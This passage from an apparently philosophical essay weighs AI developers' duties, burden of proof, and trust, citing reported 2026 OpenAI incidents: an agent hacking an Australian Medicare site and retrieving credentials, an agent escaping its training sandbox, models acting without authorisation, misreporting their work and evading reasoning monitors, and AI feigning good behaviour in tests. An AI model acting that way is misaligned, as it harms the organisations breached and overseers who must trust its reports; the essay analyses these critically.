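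At that early stage, Victor could probably have met most of his duties to both the creature and other people by staying with the creature and teaching him. Those duties came into conflict only after he had neglected them. By the time he was building the companion, he could either risk making a second killer or enrage the one he had already made.

I think Victor was right to stop making the companion. She had never been conscious, so he took nothing from her that she had ever had. He did break his promise to the creature, but he had no right to make a promise that put everyone else at risk. He could have avoided the dilemma by asking these questions before he made the creature.

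The novel is less useful for working out how to make AI safe. Shelley's creature turns violent because everyone rejects him, while an AI system might have dangerous aims no matter how kindly its makers treated it.

### Jonas's ban on gambling with humanity

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that modern technology had given people powers that older moral theories had no rules for. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979, he proposes that nobody may ever make the existence or essence of humanity "a stake in the hazards of action". Dinneen (2014) explains in *Hans Jonas’s Noble ‘Heuristics of Fear’* that Jonas was thinking more of slow environmental ruin than of nuclear war. Including humanity's "essence" makes the rule much broader, since it would also forbid gambles that could leave people alive but unrecognisable.

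Jonas wanted people to give forecasts of doom priority over forecasts of bliss, because they predict the effects of new technology badly and the stakes are so high. He called this the "heuristics of fear". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reports critics' objection that someone who always trusts the gloomier evidence will end up with false beliefs. A developer can avoid this by keeping its estimate of the risk separate from its decision. It can believe that the chance of disaster is 10% and still give the disaster more weight than the benefits when it decides what to do.

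Jonas admitted that he had not proved his principle, which he tried to ground in biology. Chernilo (2017), in *Responsibility*, sets out Jonas's argument that living things strive to go on living, so nature contains values and existence ought to be preferred to nothingness. But the fact that a tiger strives to stay alive doesn't show that there ought to be tigers. Someone who rejects this part of Jonas's philosophy can still object to risking humanity's existence, because doing so risks the lives of eight billion people.

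A harder problem for Jonas is that doing nothing also carries risk. If a superintelligence could prevent an engineered pandemic that would otherwise kill everyone, people who refused to build it would be gambling with humanity too. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, doubts that general intelligence helps a species to last, since horseshoe crabs have survived about 1,500 times as long as humans. But he considers this kind of objection the most compelling one to his view, because only an intelligent species could prevent a mass extinction. He answers that intelligence has also produced nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, and that intelligent species seem to create such dangers faster than they learn to control them. His evidence for this pattern comes only from humans, who have not yet died out.

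If every option carries some chance of extinction, Jonas's rule, taken literally, forbids them all. Rules that compare only the worst cases don't help either, because the worst case is the same whether people build superintelligence or not. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would use such a rule only under certain conditions, one of which is that people care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees. Dying patients don't meet that condition, because they care a great deal about such gains.

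A more workable version of the rule would forbid gambling with humanity's survival to make life better, but allow a gamble that reduces the total danger. This fits Jonas's purpose, since *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, presents the rule as a check on the belief that people must improve human life whatever the consequences. Suppose, with invented figures, that humanity has a 3% chance of dying out this century from other causes. Suppose also that superintelligence would remove this danger but carry a 10% risk of extinction itself. Building it now would more than triple the chance of extinction. If its own risk were 1%, not building it would be the greater risk.

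People could also wait. If the 3% is spread evenly over the century, a ten-year delay adds about 0.3 percentage points of risk. The delay would be worthwhile if ten years of safety research cut the risk from AI by more than that. Economists argue that when people expect to learn more and one option is irreversible, they should give extra weight to the option that lets them change their minds, which here is waiting.

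This calculation favours longer delays than Bostrom's because it counts only threats to humanity as a whole. Jonas's rule gives no weight to the 62 million deaths each year that are a reason to hurry in Bostrom's models. IDOS's *40 years of “The Imperative of Responsibility”* argues that caution has to go together with openness to new technology, and that anyone deciding whether to block a technology should assess its benefits as well as its risks. That seems right for most inventions, and a defender of Jonas could accept it for any that don't threaten humanity's existence.

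### Who has to prove what

Nobody knows how large the danger is, so much depends on who has to prove their case. Developers can go ahead while the experts disagree if AI counts as safe until proven dangerous, but they have to wait if it counts as dangerous until proven safe.

Environmental policy has versions of both rules. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective precautions. The declaration doesn't require anyone to prove that an activity is safe. *Gain-of-Function Research*, which is about experiments that can make viruses more dangerous, notes that the Rio version would not necessarily rule such experiments out. In 1998, a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners who met at Wingspread in Wisconsin went further and put the burden of proof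 on whoever proposes the activity.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that alarm among leading AI experts already meets the Rio standard, and that governments should not wait for certainty. It quotes the line "The proof, we fear, will kill us" on the dangers of waiting for proof of harm.

There are good reasons to make the developer show that its AI is safe. It creates the risk and expects to profit from it. It also has the model, the training records and the staff who understand them, while outsiders have only what it chooses to release. Having to show safety first gives the developer a reason to investigate, whereas being allowed to go ahead until someone proves harm gives it a reason not to look too closely. Wrongly allowing a launch can also be worse than wrongly banning one because, unlike a ban, a launch that kills everyone can't be reversed.

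A developer might object that nobody can prove a project will do no harm, and that anyone could stop one by imagining a disaster. *The Idea of Precaution* describes an alternative in which those who fear serious damage must first show that their fear is plausible. That would rule out fanciful objections, but critics of AI could easily meet this requirement because Hubinger and other developers have already said publicly that they share the fear.

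Klotz stresses that putting the burden of proof on developers is not a ban, and that they would have to show only that the risks are manageable, which doesn't require certainty. How much risk may remain is part of the general question of acceptable risk, but developers also have to work out what could count as evidence about a system nobody has built before.

Ordinary testing can't provide enough evidence that a superintelligence will behave well. To be 95% confident that a system misbehaves in fewer than one in 1,000 situations, testers need to see it behave well in about 3,000 situations chosen at random from those it will face. With a superintelligence, the most important situation is one in which it could take over, and testers can't be allowed to create that situation. They would have to rely on situations in which rebellion would fail, and a system that understood this would have a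 reason to behave well in all of them. Carlsmith's argument depends partly on this problem, because he thinks it may be much harder to build a system that never seeks power than one that does but still looks good enough to release.

Developers can show that a weaker system couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried. As systems become more capable, developers can no longer show this and would have to show why the system won't try. That requires methods for reading its aims from its internal workings, and evidence that those methods work on systems trained to hide their aims. Developers could also increase capability in small steps and stop to check their predictions after each one. If their predictions kept failing, that would show they didn't understand the system well enough to continue.

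Developers can lighten the burden by building something less dangerous. Wood (2024), in *Our moral obligation toward future sentient AIs?*, suggests trying to avoid autonomous will and fully general reasoning in advanced AI. A developer that left these out would be making something closer to a tool and would have much less to prove. When Wood presented the idea at a conference, critics objected that such systems would be less able to cure diseases, that it would be unethical to deny AI systems sentience, or that the dangerous features would emerge anyway. If those features do emerge unintentionally, developers have even more need to show what they have made.

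### Whether we owe possible minds their existence

Wood thinks this last reply confuses two cases. If a sentient AI system existed, it would be wrong to keep it as a slave, because it would suffer from the treatment. It doesn't follow that people wrong a system without feelings by declining to redesign it to have them, since it can't suffer from being left as it is.

He also compares the mistake to longtermists' concern for people not yet born, but this comparison is less convincing. A company that buries leaking poison may harm a child born in 100 years, and she will have a real complaint. We can have duties to people who will exist without having a duty to make anyone exist. Jonas held that humanity must continue, but even he accepted that what doesn't exist has no claim to existence. *Hans Jonas' Ethik der Verantwortung* (Theis, 2019) quotes him as saying that a duty to ensure that future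 people exist is hard to justify in theory, and perhaps impossible without religion.

A duty to create possible minds would also be impossible to fulfil. A developer that builds one AI system leaves countless others unbuilt, and each of those would have an equally strong claim to be created. A utilitarian may still count the happiness of new minds as a benefit, but that doesn't give the developer a duty to create them that could offset its duty to the people it endangers.

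By contrast, there can be a strong reason not to create a mind. If a developer makes a system that suffers, the system exists and has a complaint. The title page of *Frankenstein* quotes Adam's line from Milton's *Paradise Lost*: "Did I request thee, Maker, from my clay". Klotz cites Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, who think the makers of such minds would probably owe them something like what parents owe their children. He also cites Thomas Metzinger, who wants a worldwide moratorium until at least 2050 on research that risks creating artificial consciousness, because such research could lead to enormous suffering. Joanna Bryson argues that people are obliged not to build machines to which they would owe anything, partly because caring for the machines would take resources from those who already need them.

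Creating conscious systems would also make it harder to protect people. The main ways to control a system that turns out to be dangerous include confining it, altering its aims and switching it off, and each of these might wrong a system that could feel. Its developer might then have to choose between harming it and endangering everyone else. The developer can protect people without wronging anyone by not building the system in the first place.

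## Whether disregard for human lives makes a developer unsafe to trust

A developer that goes ahead and builds a powerful AI system will have some power over everyone else, so people have reason to ask whether they can trust it. Critics can argue that a developer's refusal to make a commitment already answers the question:

1. Advanced AI gives its makers power over everyone's lives.
2. Such power is safe only with someone who respects the lives under it.
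3. A developer that refuses to commit to protecting those lives does not respect them.
4. So a developer that refuses is an unsafe steward of advanced AI.

A steward holds power over what belongs to others and is answerable to them for its use. The conclusion follows if the premises are true.

AI already gives its makers some power over strangers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, reports that the company judged its model GPT-6 Astra able, if suitably equipped, to find new weaknesses in many well-defended computer systems and work out how to attack them without human direction. A developer in full control of a much stronger system would have great power over other people. If the system escaped the developer's control, everyone would still have to live with the developer's decision to build it.

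People who don't respect others may still be safe to trust with power. A passenger can safely fly with a pilot who despises her, because he would die in a crash too, the airline checks his work, and a regulator can take away his licence. Altman, Amodei and their families would also die if AI killed everyone, which is a good reason to doubt that the two men are indifferent to the danger. But a pilot who fears death still endangers his passengers if he thinks a 10% chance of crashing is worth taking.

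The airline and the regulator protect passengers whatever the pilot's character. A more accurate premise would therefore be that such power is safe only if its holder respects the lives it affects or someone else can stop the holder. This change strengthens the argument, because a binding commitment is one of the main ways outsiders can gain the power to stop a developer. If a developer refuses to make one and no law takes its place, people can rely only on the developer's character.

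### Valuing lives and respecting them

A developer might refuse a commitment and still care deeply about whether people live or die. Suppose the manager of a town's water supply learns of a drug that prevents heart attacks but occasionally causes fatal bleeding. She calculates that adding it to the water would save 50 people and kill 20, so she adds it without telling anyone. She values lives, probably more than the previous manager did, who kept the water clean but never thought about heart disease. But he respected people's lives in a way she doesn't, because he would never have drugged them without asking.

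The residents would have good reason to want him back even if her calculations were right. If she had made a mistake and the drug killed 200 people, nothing else in her reasoning would have stopped her. A manager who refused on principle to drug people without their consent would have left the water alone whatever the calculations showed. Respect for lives therefore protects people against a steward's errors as well as malice. This matters a great deal with AI because every estimate of the danger is partly a guess.

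Decker values lives the way the water manager does. He thinks some amount of safety is good, but if the only alternative were stopping AI entirely, he would build AGI "even at a substantial risk of human extinction". His reason is that everyone will die without it, so he isn't indifferent to death. But a developer who reasoned like him would protect people only while the calculation favoured it.

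Not every consequentialist would behave like the water manager. Many think that people who override others' rights for the greater good usually miscalculate, and that everyone does better if people in power keep their promises. Such a consequentialist could commit to protecting people and keep that commitment under pressure. The residents need to know whether the manager will accept a limit on what she may do to them, and her moral theory is only a rough guide to that.

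### Refusal as evidence of future conduct

A developer that refuses to make a promise may be more likely to endanger other people, even though the refusal doesn't prove that it lacks respect for them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 800 safe developers and 200 unsafe ones, which would knowingly put other people's lives at serious risk if they had enough to gain. Someone asks them all to promise not to train a more capable model until outside inspectors have approved the last one.

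If 30% of the 200 unsafe developers and 3% of the 800 safe ones refuse, then 60 unsafe developers and 24 safe ones refuse. A developer's refusal therefore raises the chance that it is unsafe from 20% to about 71% (60 of 84).

A developer's promise is much weaker evidence. The other 140 unsafe developers make the promise, along with 776 safe ones, so about 15% of those who promise are unsafe. If the promise were vaguer, more of the unsafe developers would make it. If 90% of them did, along with 95% of the safe ones, 180 of the 940 developers who promised would be unsafe. That is about 19%, so people would learn almost nothing from the promises.

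A signature is stronger evidence that a developer is safe if breaking the pledge is costly. Suppose each signatory had to hand over a large deposit and would lose it if it broke the promise. Perhaps only 20% of unsafe developers would sign, compared with 60% of safe ones. About 8% of the signatories would then be unsafe. But a refusal would become weaker evidence that a developer is unsafe, because many safe developers would also refuse to risk the money.

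| Invented pledge | Unsafe developers who sign | Safe developers who sign | Chance that a signatory is unsafe | Chance that a refuser is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definite promise | 70% | 97% | 15% | 71% |
| Vague pledge | 90% | 95% | 19% | 33% |
| Promise with a large deposit at stake | 20% | 60% | 8% | 33% |

This is hard to apply to the real companies because none of the leading ones has made a commitment that only outsiders can release it from. Since they all lack one, you can't use its absence to tell a safe company from an unsafe one. They haven't all refused one either, because nobody has asked each of them to make the same commitment and recorded the answers. Anthropic came closest to refusing when it withdrew its promise to pause. But a company that had never made such a promise would not deserve more trust than Anthropic, and if people punish only withdrawals, companies will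 learn not to make promises.

It would be more informative to ask every leading developer to sign the same text, which would take effect once the others had signed. A company that refused could not then blame its rivals for its refusal.

Refusing to sign would become weaker evidence once people relied on it. If developers lost government contracts for refusing, unsafe developers would start signing too. Suppose only 3% of them still refused, the same share as among safe developers. The refusers would then be 6 unsafe and 24 safe developers, so a refuser would be no more likely to be unsafe than any other developer. People would therefore also need a way to check whether signatories kept the promise.

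People can't count on the market to remove careless developers either. In *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that cutting corners often helps a company compete. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015. Boeing managers knew about a flaw in the 737 MAX's flight controls and played it down, and two crashes killed 346 people. Both companies are still among the largest in their industries.

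### Whether makers' values pass into the system

A second reason to worry about an uncaring developer is that its AI system might turn out uncaring too, because developers shape what their systems value. After a language model has learned from large amounts of text, people compare samples of its answers, and the developer trains it to give the kind those people prefer. An article from FASPE, an organisation that teaches professional ethics, argues that this inevitably builds the trainers' values and biases into the model. It cites a study that found a systematic bias in ChatGPT towards the Democrats in the United States, Lula in Brazil and the Labour Party in Britain.

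OpenAI's leaders are unlikely to have set out to help Lula. The bias could have come from the training text or from the people who compared the model's answers. The study is evidence that a model can pick up values from its training, but those may not be the values of the people in charge.

A model can also adopt the priorities of whoever is instructing it. The Medical Republic's *Who's accountable when your AI health assistant gets it wrong* describes a test in which ChatGPT-4 considered the case of a 14-year-old boy from the perspectives of a physician, an insurance company and the boy's parents. Its three recommendations were to start hormone therapy, to deny it and to delay the decision. If a far more capable system were just as compliant, its effect on other people would depend heavily on the character of whoever instructed it.

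But developers can't yet rely on their systems to behave as intended. When OpenAI tested GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, the model gave inaccurate reports of its own actions in some tests, though OpenAI did not want it to. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the problem to be much worse with superintelligence, and they write that a happy future "doesn't come free, packaged with any sufficiently smart mind". If they are right, a system built by very kind people could be as deadly as one built by people who cared about nobody.

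So the developer's values matter most directly if alignment succeeds. A superintelligence that carried out the water manager's wishes might kill some people to save more, while one that carried out her predecessor's wishes would not. If alignment fails, the developer's kindness could help only before the system is running, by making the developer less willing to start building it.

Developers' values can also affect which faults they accept in a system. During development, OpenAI made GPT-6.1 Astra less likely to give up when a task became difficult. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the company had to weigh this persistence against the danger that the model would do things nobody had authorised. A developer that cared little about outsiders would accept more of that danger in return for a more persistent model, even if it had no wish to harm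 them.

### Losing the right to hold power

Some critics might object to a developer that refuses to commit to protecting people, even if they expected the developer to do no harm. Suppose a judge asks a trustee who manages a child's inheritance to promise not to lend the money to his own business, and he refuses. Even if his business would double the money, the judge can remove him without predicting what he would do, because the child is entitled to a trustee who accepts the limits of the role.

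On this view, a developer that won't accept limits for the sake of the people at risk has no right to hold power over them, and a good outcome wouldn't give it that right later. Critics who take this view don't have to infer the developer's future conduct from its refusal. But they would have to change their conclusion, because showing that a developer has no right to hold power doesn't show that it would use that power dangerously.

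The comparison with the trustee is also imperfect because, unlike the trustee, nobody appointed AI developers. They have no right to act as stewards of humanity, so they can't lose that right by refusing limits. It would be more accurate to say that accepting limits is one condition of gaining it. A developer who accepts them may still need the public's consent.

A consequentialist would keep the brilliant trustee if the child would end up richer. Someone else might object that a judge can replace a trustee but has no spare developer to put in charge of AI. But unlike the inheritance, a superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so nobody has to manage it. The possibility that a worse developer would build it anyway is a separate objection.

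### Evidence about developers' attitudes

In a September 2026 essay for AI Frontiers, Hendrycks argues that "a large fraction of people involved in AI development" are utilitarians or lean heavily that way. He says this endangers humanity because some of them might risk human extinction for the sake of happier AI successors. He imagines the public voting to limit AI's power and keep humans in control. Some utilitarians might think these limits would deprive AI systems of too much future happiness, and defy the vote by releasing systems able to take control.

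Hendrycks's evidence consists mostly of personal and professional connections to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Amodei, for example, shared a house in 2016 with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded two of the movement's central organisations and now works at Anthropic. These connections show which ideas people have encountered, but not how large a risk they would impose on others. Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction. He also promotes a rival moral theory, eigenism, which gives him a reason to present utilitarianism in a bad light.

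A forum post called *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's* described the essay as well informed and urged effective altruists to have an answer ready. Readers replied that effective altruists worry about human extinction almost obsessively. They added that utilitarians may want humans to stay in control because AI systems might feel nothing or might suffer. They also said that even utilitarians who hoped for happy AI successors would have to solve alignment first.

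These replies persuasively counter the idea that utilitarians will generally be reckless. Hendrycks's worry applies to those who think AI successors would be at least as good as people. He does not show how many people with this view work at AI companies or have a say in what those companies build.

Estimates of that number are little more than impressions. Critch guesses that 10% of AI professionals would accept extinction because AI will be morally superior, and that 5% would accept it because AI will be fitter to survive. If the groups don't overlap, that makes 15%. In the Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, a 2020 interview, he recalled researchers telling him that humanity would of course go extinct and that their job was to build its replacement. He also said that "at least 30%" of researchers acknowledged the danger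 in some way. That figure doesn't show how many welcome extinction, because it includes people who told him only that things were moving fast and anything could happen.

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, thinks that few people want humans to get out of AI's way, but that those who do are "positioned in stations of great influence". Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* reports that he told the Wall Street Journal that such people regard the preference for humans as a "reprehensible mind virus". Lanier works at Microsoft, though Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* notes that he does not speak for the company. He knows the industry well, but outsiders can't check his impression. Sutton, who defends such views most openly, doesn't run a large AI company.

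People in the industry also have reason to keep quiet about these views. Hendrycks describes an xAI employee who announced that he no longer worked there because of posts about his "stance on AI philosophy". So a lack of public statements is poor evidence that few people agree with Sutton. But the employee's departure suggests that the company did not want to be associated with the view.

The AI researcher David Krueger gave a more mixed account of developers' motives in testimony to Canada's Parliament, published on openparliament.ca. He said that developers believe somebody else will build the technology if they don't, that they want to make a great deal of money, and that some of them want AI to replace humanity, which he called "an incredibly antisocial attitude". He also commended the chief executives for admitting the risk, and said they were desperate for an intervention to defuse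 the race.

If Krueger is right about that desperation, those executives are not indifferent to other people's lives. They should then welcome a commitment that would also bind their rivals. He thinks they are wrong to believe that nobody can stop the race, because governments could slow it by restricting the supply of computer chips.

Some developers who see no need for a commitment may not have studied the danger. In a survey of 111 AI experts, those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Someone who has never looked into a risk can dismiss it without any contempt for the people exposed to it. Such ignorance is still a serious fault in someone who builds the technology, but it calls for a different remedy than contempt does, because explaining the evidence might change the person's mind.

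### What OpenAI did in 2026

A company's conduct is better evidence than guesses about its employees' philosophy. OpenAI faced several decisions in 2026 in which protecting other people meant giving something up, and its record is mixed.

In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent hacked into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was testing an internal model without the full safeguards of its public products, and had asked it to research spending on medicines for skin conditions. The agent was supposed to use published figures. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed anyone's medical records, but the agent did run commands on the server and retrieve internal files.

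Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports, based on emails released to the Australian parliament, that OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. The company told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, at least 29 days later. It wrote to an address that the agency uses for security tips from the public, and staff did not see the email until the next afternoon. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived, but the Australian government was responsible for that further delay.

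At a parliamentary hearing in October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him as saying that it had learned "it is better to inform even with partial information". Even after the delay, OpenAI's account was inaccurate. Its email said that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords and keys, but its public statement on 28 September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI may have discovered this after sending the email, but the agency needed an early warning because the facts were uncertain.

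None of this shows that OpenAI doesn't care whether Australians live or die. Nobody was hurt, and Kwon explained that staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and contacted their technical counterparts. But a steward has to be answerable to the people whose property it affects, and they couldn't hold OpenAI to account for the breach during the four weeks or more it took to tell them.

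Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not reported it. A company that cared only about its reputation could have said nothing. OpenAI apologised for both the breaches and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). By the time of the hearing, it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents and was spending more than $500,000 a day reviewing old records for further incidents. When it found another breach in New South Wales, it told the state government within 48 hours, as KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports.

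Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had been trying to come up with a standard for its own voluntary actions. A commitment made before the tests could have provided one. If OpenAI had promised to notify any outside organisation within three days of finding that an agent had entered the organisation's systems, the security team would not have had to decide whether it knew enough to send the email. People could also have judged the delay against a rule the company had accepted.

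OpenAI responded much faster when an agent got past its restrictions on 20 September. The agent was in a training run and should have had no internet access, but it reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system flagged this after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The pause is evidence that OpenAI was willing to delay its own work for safety without waiting for anyone to be hurt.

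The pause was short, however. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI restarted training on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, having blocked internet access and used teams of agents to look for ways out. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, published a review they had done earlier in the year. It found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, so outsiders had to take its word for it.

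On 28 September OpenAI also said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. In tests, the model had sometimes done things users hadn't authorised and failed to report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). A company gives up more by shelving a planned release than by signing a vague pledge, so shelving one is better evidence of care. But customers don't want an assistant that misreports its work, so a company that cared only about its customers might have shelved the model too.

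By November OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the company's safety report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this, but the report also shows that the company, while free to set its own standards for release, was willing to release a model that was in some ways harder to supervise than its predecessor.

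These decisions suggest that OpenAI has some regard for outsiders, since it stopped work and withheld a product when it saw a problem. But it also decided how long to stop, when to tell the people affected by a breach, and what counted as good enough. A commitment would oblige it to protect people even when it would rather not.

### Objections to judging developers by their character

Critics have reason to examine a developer's character as well as its plans, because outsiders depend on the developer to report its test results honestly and to stop if they are bad. An inspector can confirm that a dishonest engineer's bridge design is sound by checking the drawings, but nobody can yet check the design of a superintelligence in this way.

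The objection does count against condemning everyone who works at an AI company. *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working in the AGI industry* argues that sharing technical concerns isn't enough, and that the public should shame the groups that impose these risks. But a company's refusal to make a commitment reflects decisions by its directors and investors that many employees may oppose. Hubinger and Marks, for example, gave their public warnings while working at Anthropic. Shame would also most affect developers who already care what other people think, and less scrupulous people might replace them if they left the field.

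Hendrycks suggests that the government may eventually have to block the influence of utilitarians inside AI companies. That would punish people for their beliefs, including those who would never endanger anyone. It would also miss people who hold more conventional moral views but take the same risks for money. A government could protect people better by requiring the same inspections and limits of every developer, whatever its staff believe about ethics.

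An honest developer might refuse a commitment because it doesn't know whether it could keep it. Anthropic gave this kind of reason when it said it could not commit to following its industry-wide standard alone. If many safe developers refuse out of honesty, a refusal is much weaker evidence that a developer is unsafe than it was in the invented example. If 15% of the safe developers refuse instead of 3%, while 30% of the unsafe ones still do, then 120 safe and 60 unsafe developers refuse, so only a third of those that refuse are unsafe. If safe and unsafe developers refuse at the same rate, a refusal is no evidence of whether a developer is safe.

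A developer that doesn't know whether its system will be safe can't honestly guarantee that it will be, but it can honestly promise not to build the system until outsiders are satisfied. Its uncertainty about the danger is a reason to make that promise. Similarly, an engineer who can't guarantee that a dam will never burst can still promise not to fill the reservoir until an inspector has approved the wall.

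Uncertainty about what rivals will do is a better reason to hesitate. A developer in that position could still explain which promise it can't make, offer the strongest one it can keep, and say what would have to change for it to promise more. If it refuses even a promise that takes effect only when its rivals join, or a promise to report breaches within three days, it can't plausibly claim to be refusing out of honesty.

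Finally, a developer's good character doesn't make its AI system safe. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne doubt that people will survive by aligning very powerful AI with human values, partly because they expect such systems to form goals that conflict with ours. A developer's good intentions would not remove that conflict, and the developer can't simply test for it. According to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026), OpenAI wrote on 3 December 2026 that "measuring alignment is difficult".

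The steward argument can hold even if good character isn't enough to make a developer safe. A patient needs a surgeon who knows how to operate and who won't experiment on him without asking. But if nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe, replacing an uncaring developer with a caring one would reduce the danger only if the caring one behaved differently. The difference would be clearest when safety tests were inconclusive. A developer that treated protecting other people's lives as a limit on what it could do would wait for better evidence, while one that only weighed expected deaths against expected benefits might go ahead if the benefits looked large enough.

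## The reply that someone worse would build it

A developer may agree that superintelligence is dangerous and that nobody consented to it, but reply that if careful people refuse to build it, careless people will build it instead and put everyone in more danger. According to Coxon, many people at Anthropic reason this way.

### George and the keener chemist

Philosophers argued about this excuse long before anyone applied it to AI. In his half of *Utilitarianism for and against* (Smart and Williams, 1973), Bernard Williams describes George, a new chemistry PhD who can't find work. His health is poor, and supporting him and their small children is wearing his wife out. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such weapons and wants to refuse. The older chemist replies that the post will then go to another young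 chemist who has no such scruples and will probably push the research along faster, which is partly why the older chemist wants George to have it.

Williams thinks a utilitarian has to tell George to take the job and to find the answer obvious. Utilitarians hold people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. They therefore care how much research gets done, but not who does it. Williams thinks each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves. If George treats his opposition to these weapons as one more unpleasant feeling to weigh against a salary, he loses his integrity in the most literal sense, because that opposition is part of who he is.

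In Williams's other case, an army captain is about to have 20 captives shot. He offers to free the other 19 if Jim, a visiting botanist, shoots one himself. Williams grants that Jim should perhaps accept, but doesn't think this is obvious. The captives are begging Jim to accept, whereas the people at risk from AI haven't asked developers to build it. Williams adds that if Jim refused and the captain said "you leave me with no alternative", the captain would be lying. Similarly, if a careful developer refused to build AI and a careless one went ahead, the careless one would be responsible for what it built. But that doesn't show that the careful one was right to refuse.

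Jonathan Glover replied to Williams in a 1975 paper, "It makes no difference whether or not I do it". He points out that the excuse would cover almost anything, since somebody will always agree to be a hired killer or to run a gas chamber. But Glover is a consequentialist, so he can't reject the excuse just because it would justify terrible acts. Instead, he looks for effects that it leaves out. George could look for more useful research, which the keener man probably wouldn't have done. His refusal might make weapons research a little less respectable among his colleagues. If he took the job and deliberately worked slowly, he would have to deceive people every day, and the habit might spread to the rest of his life.

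Glover accepts that these effects won't always be large enough, so a scientist with no influence, a large family and no other offers might be right to take the job. Glover calls the refusal to have any part in evil the "Solzhenitsyn principle", after the Russian novelist's remark that a brave man won't take part in a lie even if the lie comes to rule the world. Glover objects that the brave man's refusal may harm other people. If Jim refuses, 19 people die who could have lived, and we can think he chose wrongly even if we admire his horror of killing.

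George's case differs from an AI company's because the laboratory has only one post, so he keeps the keener man out by taking it. A new AI company leaves its rival in place, and the rival keeps building with one more competitor to beat. George also makes the world safer by working slowly, while a careful developer has to finish first. His case is therefore a better guide for a researcher deciding whether to join a company than for someone deciding whether to found one.

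### Three claims in one excuse

The excuse combines three claims: that the rival would build the system anyway, that the rival's system would be more dangerous, and that this makes it permissible for the careful developer to build. Any of them could be false even if the other two were true.

Scientists joined the Manhattan Project largely because they feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. When it became clear that he wouldn't, the physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned. Nearly all his colleagues stayed, and the United States used the bomb on Japan after Germany had surrendered. So people can keep building a weapon after the rival they feared has dropped out.

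A developer can also easily believe that its rivals are more dangerous than it is. If five companies each think they are the safest, at least four of them are wrong.

Even when the rival really is more dangerous, abstaining may lower the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful developer's system would carry a 10% risk of killing everyone and a rival's 15%, and that the first system finished settles the outcome. If the careful developer abstains, the total risk is 15% multiplied by the chance that the rival builds, which is less than 10% whenever that chance is below two-thirds. If the chance is 50%, for example, the risk falls to 7.5%.

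Competition may also make the careful developer less careful. If rushing to stay ahead raises its own risk to 14%, compared with the rival's 15%, abstaining lowers the total risk unless the rival's chance of building is above 14/15, or about 93%. A developer should also allow for bias in its own favor. If it estimates its risk at 10% but admits a one-in-four chance that the true figure is 20%, its expected risk is 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 20% = 12.5%, and abstaining is better unless the rival has more than an 83% chance of building.

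These sums assume that nobody else builds once the careful developer has finished, which favours that developer. If the rival instead builds its own system a year later, the chance that at least one of the two systems kills everyone is 1 − 0.90 × 0.85, or 23.5%. If the careful developer had abstained, the risk would have been 15% at most. Building first would lower the risk only if it helped the rival cut its own risk from 15% to below about 5.6%, or if the careful developer could stop the rival from building. A company able to stop every other company and government from building superintelligence would hold enormous power over them, and people would also have to trust it with that power.

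Suppose the rival is certain to build, its system would be worse, and the careful developer could prevent that by going first. Everybody would then have a better chance of survival if the careful developer built, so a contractualist would struggle to find anyone with a reasonable objection. A defender of rights might still object that a burglar can't excuse himself for stealing jewels by showing that a greedier burglar was on the way. But we would think differently of someone who took the jewels first to return them to their owner. A developer that says it is building to protect other people should be willing to show that it holds its lead on their behalf, for example by letting outsiders decide how to use it.

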